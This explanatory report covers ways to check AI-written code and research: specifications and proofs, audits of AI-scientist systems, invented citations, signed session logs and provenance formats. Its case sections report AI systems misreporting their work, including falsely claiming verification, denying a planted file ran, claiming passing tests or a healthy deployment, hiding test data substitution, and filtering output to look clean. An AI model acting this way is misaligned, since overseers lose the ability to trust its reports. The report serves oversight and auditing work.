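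Formal verification proves that code behaves as specified on every valid input, instead of testing a sample. The programmer first writes the specification in a formal language. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes it as a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines a correct output. For the postage program, the precondition might be that the parcel weighs more than 0 and at most 30 kg and that the carrier serves the destination. The postcondition might be that the price equals the tariff's price for that weight and zone plus the surcharge. A proof that the program meets this specification covers every such parcel, including the 2.35 kg parcel to Norway that the hand-written tests left out.

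In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator Leo de Moura explains that someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust only one small part of Lean, the part that checks the proof. They also have to trust the specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the work into writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the two agree. A computer can check the proof, but no proof can establish that the specification is what the customer wanted. If a specification for parcel prices covers only domestic parcels, the program can charge any price for a parcel to Norway and still be proved correct.

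Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters for AI-written code. They built a specification and a proof for each of the 500 tasks, then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help. The results for formal specifications are averages over three verification tools:

| What the model had | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a second check |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
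| The places to change | 88.2% | not tested |
| A formal specification it wrote itself | 84.8% | 84.7% (proof) |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% (proof) |

The model solved about 10 percentage points more tasks with a correct formal specification than without help, and only about 3 of those points can come from learning which parts of the code to change. It gained nothing from writing its own specification. Its code nearly always satisfied that specification, but about half of the specifications for the tasks it solved failed an audit. Many proofs were therefore sound but proved an inadequate claim. The faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour. Letting one agent write both a program and its tests has the same weakness.

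In Ma and colleagues' study, 17.8 points of the English group's passes failed a second check, compared with 0.9 points of the formal group's. They conclude that a specification must be formal to close the gap left by tests, but the two groups faced different checks. The audit compared the English group's finished patches with the human fix, while the proof applied to a translation of the formal group's code. They would have to run the audit on both groups to settle the matter.

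Most of what the proofs guarantee also depends on assumptions. Proving every existing function that a patch uses would take too much work, so Ma and colleagues described those functions with axioms, statements the proof assumes, and tested the axioms on generated inputs. The projects are in Python, but two of the three tools verify code in another language, so language models had to judge whether the verified version did the same thing as the actual patch. A proof covers every input, but whether it applies to the running program depends on these tests and judgments.

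A proof also leaves out much of what maintainers object to. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to SWE-Bench Pro, it failed on 22 of 266 tasks, mostly because the patch only renamed or moved code. Such changes can make a program easier to maintain without changing any result that a specification describes.

### Faults that only the record shows

AI-written code doesn't always show how the model produced it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought noted that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which were software versions released after the code it was working on. The model was drawing on the real fix from its training data, but the patch alone would have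 looked like good judgment or a lucky guess.

Here OpenAI learned something from the visible reasoning that no test of the patch could have shown. But the hint experiments suggest that a model could remember a fix without mentioning it, so it would be unsafe to conclude from the lack of a mention that the model didn't remember one.

A log is better evidence than the output when the agent looked the answer up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The research organisation Epoch AI prevents this by deleting the later history and cutting off network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Cognition allows internet use but gives zero to any run that consulted a source containing the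 solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

A copied fix may work perfectly, so a maintainer who needs only that fix loses little by not knowing it was copied, provided the licence allows copying. But someone who uses the fix to predict how the agent will do on a new problem, where there is nothing to copy, would be badly misled. The same problem arises when an agent reads a teammate's hack before writing its own code. A reader can find the hack in the code, but needs the log to learn where it came from and which other agents saw it.

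A long session log is poor evidence of careful work. In Pigott's benchmark, the median run took between 33 and 166 steps depending on the model, and the number of steps had little relation to the score.

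## Audits of research: the paper alone and the paper with its logs

A reader can run a program to check it, but a paper only describes an experiment done elsewhere. The paper's claim depends on choices that its authors need not mention, such as which data they used, how many methods they tried and which results they left out.

### Twenty worthless methods

Suppose an AI system looks for a way to predict which parcels will arrive late. It tries 20 methods, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. As with the twenty analyses in the earlier example, the chance of at least one false success is 64% if the attempts are independent:

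1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If the system tries 20 methods and reports only the best one, the winning score will be too high. If each method guesses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no test questions, the average score will be about 50%, but the best of the 20 will typically get about 53%.

A reader who knows about all 20 attempts can demand stronger evidence. Accepting only results that luck would produce at most 0.25% of the time brings the chance of at least one false success back to about 5%. The reader needs process evidence to set this threshold, because the paper doesn't report the number of attempts. Another remedy is to test the winning method on fresh data. A worthless method would pass both stages only about 3% of the time (0.64 × 0.05). This is an output check, so it works even if nobody knows how many methods the system tried, but someone has to collect the data and run the test.

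A reader who has neither a record of the work nor fresh data can at best calculate whether hidden selection could explain a result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) does this for public rankings of language models, where a developer might test several versions privately and submit the best. The calculation can show that a model's lead is small enough for such selection to explain, but not that any developer did it.

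### Two AI scientists and an invented task

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that a paper by their system, The AI Scientist, passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined what such systems do before the paper appears. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a problem they invented so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The researchers tested separately for each of four faults.

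The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 data sets on which to test its method. The data sets had random names and came in random order, but each was listed with the best score so far, which was higher for easier sets. Difficulty had little effect on Agent Laboratory's choices. In 82.4% of the 945 runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the scores, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't.

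To find out whether the systems trained on the test answers, Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. In 20 runs of each system, they found no sign that it had used the test answers, but the systems sometimes left out or replaced test data. Agent Laboratory used only part of the test data in one run and made up a synthetic data set in another, and disclosed neither in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 did one or the other in five runs and did not always disclose it. Three of those five runs reported 100% accuracy, which a reviewer who didn't know about the wrong answers could have taken for an excellent result.

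The third possible fault was reporting whichever measure looked best. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and altered the test data to lower one of them. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked the higher one, but the choices were erratic. When one particular measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was higher or lower. In 16 of its 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported only other measures, such as its error on the training data.

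The last fault was using test results to choose what to report, as in the example of the 20 methods. Machine learning researchers normally compare methods on validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 projects and had each system choose the best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had each system choose again.

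| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so both systems were using them to choose. They could do this because the part of each system that ranks the attempts receives the test scores along with everything else. Developers could fix this by withholding the test scores from that part. The experiment doesn't show how much the fault inflates results in ordinary use, because the researchers made the test scores conflict with the other scores as strongly as possible.

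### An audit with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the four faults, using written instructions for detecting each. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
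|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

From the paper alone, the auditor caught 47.0% of the faults but also flagged 44.3% of the projects without them. With the logs and code, it caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 30.0%. Suppose one paper in ten has a particular fault. If the auditor sees only the paper and finds nothing wrong, the chance of the fault falls from 10% to 9.6%, so the audit is almost worthless. If it also has the logs and code and still finds nothing, the chance falls to 3.3%. Even then, only about 22% of the papers it flags will have the fault, so someone has to investigate before accusing anyone.

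*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), the journal version of the study, adds a fifth fault: replacing or altering the data without disclosing it. Accuracy in this version was 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code.

Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers made their examples. The systems hadn't trained on test data or deliberately misused measures, so Luo and colleagues planted those two faults. For the first fault, they edited a project's code to include the test data in the training data, and changed the logs to match. An auditor with the code could find the edited lines, but a paper written before the edit would not reflect the change. However, the other two faults in the table occurred naturally. On those too, the auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the paper, and improved by 15 to 17 percentage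 points with the logs and code.

The study has other limits. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old. A human specialist might learn more from a paper than this auditor did, and the auditor's instructions covered only faults the researchers already had in mind. The logs help an auditor only if they are genuine.

Some faults leave traces in the paper. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) detects tables of invented results by looking for a mismatch between a table's text and its numbers. It reports a high detection rate with few false alarms, though the method did less well on tables from AI systems that weren't used to develop it. It recommends the method only for deciding which papers people should inspect.

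### Reviewing 140 AI-written papers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these reviews in *FARS*. They had their own automated system write 166 machine learning papers, at a cost of about $1,120 each, and kept the plans, code, logs and raw results. Reviewers had to check each paper's claims against these records. Of the 88 volunteers recruited, 55 submitted reviews, and the 282 valid reviews covered 140 of the papers.

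Reviewers reported integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). Of the reviews that reported a violation, 16 described invented or unverifiable results, 20 described invented methods or comparisons, and 13 described invented citations, with some overlap. FARS produced these papers even though it checks numbers against its saved results before it finishes a paper. Reviewers complained more often about how FARS designed its experiments, for example about unfair comparisons or omitted unfavourable runs.

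Tang and colleagues conclude that the records exposed problems that ordinary peer review could not. That is plausible, but nobody reviewed the papers without the records, so the study can't show how much the records added. Reviewers who had the records also didn't always find the same faults. At least 31 of the 39 papers had a violation reported by only one reviewer, although some of those papers had only one reviewer. One paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, and only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about its records.

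Reviewers reported violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and 2.0% of those that gave a 6. The reviewers had already seen the records when they chose a rating, and a reviewer who finds invented results will naturally give a low one, so these figures don't show that a paper that looks good is probably honest.

A log that shows careful work doesn't guarantee that the result is right either. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) scored research agents separately on whether they followed a list of required steps and whether they got the right answer. One question asked how many points the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 had scored in a particular race. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for its process but gave a wrong answer because it misidentified the drivers. GPT-4.1 got the answer right but scored 84 for its process, losing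 points because it added the numbers itself instead of using a calculator or code. The study covered only 20 questions, but one such case is enough to show that a good process score can't replace checking the answer.

Repeating an experiment is a stronger check than reading about it, but the person or AI repeating it can also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a case from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers of an AI-assisted reproduction effort claimed that a paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that their reproduction had compared running times in different units. At another conference, MLSys 2026, an AI agent sometimes read training logs supplied by the authors instead of repeating the full training. Reading logs takes much less computation, but it makes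 the check depend on the authors' records.

### Invented citations

Anyone can detect a reference to a nonexistent paper by looking it up, without logs or special expertise, but reviewers miss many of them. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a scan of 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, found 100 invented citations in 53 papers. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such citation at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. People submitted these papers, but AI tools probably produced most of the invented references.

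In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases of published work for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references never match, for instance because of formatting errors, so they used the rate of unmatched references from before language models were common as a baseline and treated the later excess as invented. They estimate that four large collections of papers contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few. About 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, got past its moderators. In biology preprints that were later published, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version.

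Another audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found 4,046 invented references among about 97 million in biomedical papers, or 0.004%, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues put the rate in a similar collection much higher, at 0.27% in 2025. The periods differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Topaz's group checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and many invented references have neither. Both audits found a steep rise. In Topaz's data, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

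An invented reference is an error in the paper and also evidence about the process, because it shows that nobody looked up that source. People disagree about how much it reveals about the rest of the paper. arXiv's policy, quoted by FlowingData (2026), is that clear evidence of unchecked AI output "means we can't trust anything in the paper". Two former medical journal editors argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented sources. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and he thinks many were honest mistakes.

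arXiv's inference is reasonable as a ground for suspicion, but "anything" goes too far. A careless reference list makes careless experiments more likely without proving them, and a reader can still check the data. The opposite inference is weaker still. Software can look up every reference automatically, so a system can produce a perfect reference list and still choose its results by their test scores.

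### What conferences and arXiv now require

arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains clear evidence that they didn't check AI output. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. As CERN Courier (2026) explains, such evidence includes invented references and comments that the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

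The machine-learning conference ICLR announced that for its 2026 meeting it would reject papers without review if their authors had used language models extensively and not disclosed it. ICLR also gives authors a sample disclosure that lists the tasks they used AI for and explains how they checked its work. The authors remain responsible for any falsehood a model produces. NeurIPS has stricter rules for position papers, which argue for a view. People must write most of the text, and authors must state how they used AI.

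A disclosure of this kind can be true and complete without revealing the faults that Luo and colleagues found, because authors may not know that the AI system running their experiments tried 20 methods or replaced the test data. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out on their own. They acknowledge that storage and proprietary systems could make this difficult, and suggest using AI to read the logs, which would bring back the false alarms that their own auditor produced.

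### Fixing the process in advance

Scientists used preregistration to deal with hidden selection long before AI systems wrote papers. Researchers publicly record their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before they see the results. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) traces the idea to proposals from the 1960s that reviewers should judge studies without seeing the results. Medical journals later refused to publish clinical trials that hadn't been registered in advance. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes a similar "prospective publication contract" for conferences.

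If the system with 20 worthless methods had to register one and test only that one, its chance of a false success would be 5% instead of 64%. If it registered all 20, readers would know to demand stronger evidence. Either way, readers could compare a short plan with the paper instead of reading a long log. A log is better for finding departures from the plan that the paper doesn't mention, such as Agent Laboratory's use of only part of the test data.

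A research plan needs someone to enforce it. FARS turned every proposal into a detailed plan before running the main experiments, but its reviewers still found papers that left out unfavourable runs.

Preregistration also depends on the researchers not yet knowing the result. In a clinical trial, this is fairly easy to ensure, because the patients haven't been treated yet. An AI system that works on existing data could try all 20 methods in an afternoon, register the one that gave the best result, and then run it again as the planned test. The registration's date would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the method was chosen before the result was known.

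The system therefore must not have access to the test data until it has registered its plan. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* describes a project that did this with AI assistance. The team studied how provincial funding guidelines had changed over the years, and registered a test to run on years whose documents none of them had read. The result triggered the "no-go" rule they had set for themselves.

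## Records of how work was made and what they prove

A registration can carry a genuine date and still give a false picture of how someone chose the method. Logs and provenance records have the same weakness, because a record can be sound in one respect and misleading in another. There are four separate questions to ask about a record:

1. Is it unaltered?
2. Is it from the source it names?
3. Is it complete?
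4. Are its contents true?

Suppose the postage agent's log contains the line "ran 40 tests, 40 passed". Cryptography is a good way to check that the shop has the exact file the agent's software saved and that the file came from the company that runs the agent. Even if both are true, the file could leave out an earlier run in which 12 tests failed, or the agent could have typed that line without running any tests. To check for those problems, the shop needs to know what wrote the log and what else it can compare the log with.

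### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the string is always 64 characters long, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. If the shop writes down a log's hash on Monday and gets the same hash on Friday, nobody has changed the log. A hash that arrives together with the log is much weaker evidence, since anyone who edits the log can compute a new hash.

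A digital signature solves that problem. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. A program computes the signature from the secret key and the file's content, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the content. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this content. It identifies the source only if the public key belongs to the company and nobody has stolen the secret one.

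Logs can also use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a package for agent sessions that contains a hash-chained log, a signature over the chain and a script for checking the package. If someone later deletes an entry that records a failed test, the hash of the next entry no longer matches. This protects the log against later changes by outsiders. But whoever controls both the log and the key can leave out the failed run, build an unbroken chain from the remaining entries and sign it. A forger could also include a script that always reports success, so a recipient should check the package with a program from another source.

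### Tracing a line of code to a model

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open format for recording which parts of a program an AI wrote. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a proposal for comment. The specification includes an example record, with these main parts:

| Part of the record | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Time | 23 January 2026, 14:30 UTC |
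| Version of the project | the 40-character code of a Git commit |
| Tool | Cursor 2.4.0 |
| File | src/utils/parser.ts |
| Lines | 42 to 67 |
| Contributor | AI, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Conversation | a web link |
| Hash of the lines | murmur3:9f2e8a1b |

Most programmers use Git to store successive versions of a project, each of which is called a commit. To find out who wrote a line, a programmer first uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up the trace record for that commit and file and finds the range that contains the line. The record links that range to the model that wrote the code and the conversation in which it was written. The programmer has to start with the commit because the record's line numbers refer to the file as it was at that commit, and later edits may have moved the line.

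The hash in the example helps programmers track a block of code when it moves. It offers little protection against forgery, since murmur3 is built for speed and eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion values. The format has no signature, so anyone who can edit the record can change the model's name. The format also leaves storage to each tool, so any protection has to come from the way the tool stores the record.

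Cursor says the format does not attempt to assess quality. A correct postage program and a table of 40 expected prices could have the same kind of record, listing the same model and session. The format also leaves out what a model learned in training, so it wouldn't have revealed that GPT-5.2 was reproducing a published fix from its training data. Most of the basic facts are optional. The shortest valid record in the specification shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, and omits the model, conversation and project version. The longer example has an extra field called "confidence" with a value of 0.95 and no explanation of what it measures, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a quality score.

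Knowing who wrote the code can still help a reviewer. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Documenting AI-generated code commits* that this information can show reviewers where to look, because humans and AI fail in different ways. It can also help programmers trace a fault discovered years later and find others with the same cause. The argument doesn't depend on AI code being better or worse than human code. Spinellis gives no data for it, but the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR found different faults in different models' work, which is a reason to record which model was used as well as that an AI was involved. A reviewer who knows that the postage program was written by an agent that could see the tests could check first for hard-coded prices.

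Spinellis proposes that programmers add lines to each commit message giving the tool, the model, the task and the prompts. Another line, marked "often omitted", is for the model's reasoning. In his example, the model used 607 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, but the message includes none of that reasoning.

### Recording the whole session

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a broader format that covers everything that happened in a session, with separate entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events such as a change of permissions. Like Agent Trace, it can link files and line ranges to conversations. Agent Trace would lead the postage shop to a conversation that may no longer be online, while this record would contain the commands and what they returned.

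The format is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The second version is dated 31 August 2026. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. According to the February version, the part linking files to conversations had not yet been tried on real session data.

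The draft adds an envelope that holds the record and a signature over it. The envelope also contains a summary with the session's identifier, the agent's vendor, and the start and end times, but the signature doesn't cover this summary. Someone could change the vendor's name there and the signature would still be valid, so a careful reader takes these details from the signed record.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the signature shows that the signer produced the record, but doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. Changes made before signing leave no trace, and software may sign only at set checkpoints or when the conversation ends, so there is always some time when they could be made. The signer also supplies the timestamps, so a dishonest signer can backdate them unless an independent service confirms the time. An agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify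 entries, so the draft has a field for naming the recording tool separately from the agent. The field is useful, but its content is just another claim in the record, so someone has to confirm that the agent had no control over the tool.

Slides presenting the draft at an IETF meeting went much further, promising "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" and non-repudiation, which means that a signer can't later deny having signed. The draft's own security section supports neither promise. On non-repudiation, it explains that a signer could claim the key was stolen or dispute the time of signing. A shop that had seen only the slides might well stop checking, and would then be worse off than if it had an unsigned log and read it with suspicion.

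The gap is widest for the reasoning entries. If someone had signed the session in which a model argued that fish causes cancer, the signature would prove that the model wrote the argument, but the argument would still omit the hint behind it. One reason the draft gives for keeping records is that visible reasoning may differ from the real reasoning, and an auditor can compare the visible reasoning with the model's actions. This comparison can catch a model that writes that it will leave the tests alone and then edits them, but not an influence that changes the answer without any separate action.

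### What the model reported and what the records showed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state falsely that it had computed and verified an equation. When challenged, the model found that the script just assigned the expected value, and that the integral meant to produce this value had never done so. According to OpenAI's summary, the model knew the claim was false when it wrote it. That finding comes from an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, so it is less certain than the facts about the script.

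This case also shows how much detail a log needs. Suppose the postage agent writes a script that contains only "price = 12.40" and then runs it. A list of commands will show that the script ran without errors, and the output will show the expected price. Both records are accurate and seem to support the claim that the agent calculated the price, so the log also needs to include the text of the script, which shows that the agent just typed the price in.

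Models also deny things that did happen. *Module shadowing* occurs when Python loads a file from the working folder instead of the library with the same name, which an attacker can exploit to run code. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), a planted file ran this way in 62 trials. In one trial, the model GLM-5.3 claimed that the file had never run, although an independent audit log recorded 19 executions. Only 13 of the 62 final reports mentioned the security problem, even though the agents had expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of the trials. The full sessions therefore contained much more of what the agents had noticed than the reports did.

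Inspecting the finished folder also wouldn't have settled whether the planted file had run. The file left a marker when it ran, but in ten trials the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end. In another trial the file never ran, and the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they had a history of the file system that didn't depend on the agent's account.

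Outright inventions like these may not be the most common problem. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, false claims often appeared beside real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had checked the previous version, which was still running. Another agent reported that its fix was already in a merged set of changes, but the project had merged those changes more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. A recipient who only confirmed that a health check or an upload had taken place would have accepted both reports, so the log has to show which version each result belongs to.

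It is hard to say how often agents make such claims, because the rate depends on the tool and what is counted. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* compared agents' final messages with their command logs. It counted runs in which an agent claimed tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most other configurations never did.

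### What a log leaves out

Even an accurate record may leave out too much. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one output format of Gemini CLI shows how many times the agent used each tool but not the commands it ran. An auditor could see that the agent had used the command line twelve times, but not whether it had run the tests.

An agent can also limit what a log contains through the commands it chooses, even if the recorder saves everything it receives. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered the output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". The log kept the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the program prints the same line even when it finds problems.

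Full transcripts don't always settle a dispute. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a challenge. For 56 of them (14%), the records did not show what had happened. Code, images or details of the running system were sometimes missing.

Logs record what an agent did but not why. In an example from *EPISTEME* (2026), an agent has to make a failing set of tests pass. It runs a command that puts a # at the start of line 22 of the test file, which makes Python ignore that line, and then runs the tests. The agent may be disabling the failing test or removing a line that was itself a mistake. *EPISTEME* proposes that the software around the model refuse every command until the model declares the kind of action and its reason for taking it.

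The declared reason is the model's own account, and the hint experiments suggest that it may leave out what influenced the choice. It is still useful because an auditor can compare it with the command. If the declared reason is only to read the test file but the command changes line 22, the auditor can see the mismatch without knowing the agent's motive.

### Attestations for software builds

Programmers faced a related problem before agents wrote much code. A build turns source code into the program that people install, and someone who has only the finished program can't easily tell which source it came from. Two open frameworks, in-toto and SLSA, address this with attestations, which are signed statements about how a program was built.

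With in-toto, each step, such as testing or packaging, produces a signed list of its input and output files, identified by their hashes. The project owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may perform them. A recipient's software can then check that every step took place and that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next. Cryptography does help with completeness here, because the check fails if a required step is missing, but it can't reveal an action that the plan doesn't mention.

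Comparing the hashes of the tested and delivered files would have caught the false report in *AgentSWE* about a program that the agent had never run in its delivered form, because the hashes would not have matched.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the evidence about how software was built. Level 1 requires a statement describing the build. Level 2 requires the service that ran the build to create and sign the statement. Level 3 also requires that service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. Logs of an AI agent's work need the same separation, since the agent can't forge an entry if it can't reach the recorder or the key.

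An attestation of this kind connects a program to its source code, but doesn't show that the source code is right. If the agent used last year's tariff, the wrong prices will still come with a valid attestation. A program built with Thompson's altered compiler would also have a valid attestation, as long as the build service used that compiler in the normal way.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify situations that may create a risk. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether someone can repay a loan. Having an agent write a postage program is not a high-risk use, and neither is most use of AI to write code or do research.

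Under the Act, most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, so an organisation has to check whether the duty applies to it yet.

The duty also covers less than a recipient of AI work might want. Article 12 requires events to be logged but does not mention a model's reasoning. Birkholz and colleagues quote rules that demand protection against tampering, including standards for payment cards and US government cloud services, but they do not quote the AI Act among them. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, because several other rules require longer storage than the Act does.

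### Who keeps these records, and who reads them

There is little evidence on how many teams keep detailed records of their agents' work. In April 2026 the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) placed Agent Trace in the "Assess" category of its guide to new tools, meaning that it is worth exploring. Thoughtworks saw early signs of adoption, including support in the coding agents Cline and OpenCode. The sessions that Yang and colleagues studied came from developers who chose to install a logging tool and publish the results, so these developers probably cared more about records than most.

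A stored log may go unread. Yang and colleagues observe that developers often read only the agent's report before they accept the work, and an agent that continues the job later has no other account of it. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports missing records of human review, which also suggests that logs go unread, since people who don't review the code are unlikely to read a much longer log of how the agent wrote it.

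However, skipping the log can lead to extra work later. When users challenged a false claim, dealing with it typically took three more messages from the user and five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. In a tenth of cases it took more than half an hour. These figures include only false claims that somebody noticed.

Software can do much of the reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that goes through a report claim by claim and compares each with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

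| Method | False or unsupported claims caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, simply asked to find unfaithful claims | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| Detector with a list of error types | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The detector caught an agent that claimed to have built an endlessly scrolling list, when the page had a "Load more" button. Some of its false alarms came from requiring too much proof. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, although that installation normally creates the file and the log showed that it had succeeded. The people who labelled the claims may have made some of the same mistakes as the detector, so its real accuracy could be lower than measured. The detector also relies on the log, so it can't catch a false report if the log contains the same falsehood.

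Privacy is a harder problem. A complete log can contain passwords, customers' addresses and whole files that the agent opened. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the reasoning entries may also contain guesses about a user's health or political opinions that the user never stated. Some providers encrypt the reasoning, so an auditor needs their help to read it. Even if the whole record is encrypted, the summary outside it can reveal which vendor's agent someone used and when.

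Removing private material conflicts with keeping a complete record. A proposed extension to a related IETF format would let someone remove a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keep the rest. Removing an entry invalidates an ordinary signature over the whole record, so someone has to sign the shortened version. If the postage shop receives that version, it has to trust whoever shortened it that the missing entry held a customer's address and not a failed test.

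## Case reports from mathematics: proofs checked by computer

Someone who receives a formal proof and wants to know only whether the theorem is true doesn't need records such as logs or written reasoning. These may explain how the author found the proof, but the program that checks it doesn't use them. Checking the output is therefore closer to being enough in mathematics than in code or research. The formal proofs that AI companies released in the autumn of 2026 show what a recipient still has to examine.

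### How Lean checks a proof

Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a proof about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements. Each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A clerk who didn't understand the subject could check such a list line by line. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written strictly this way.

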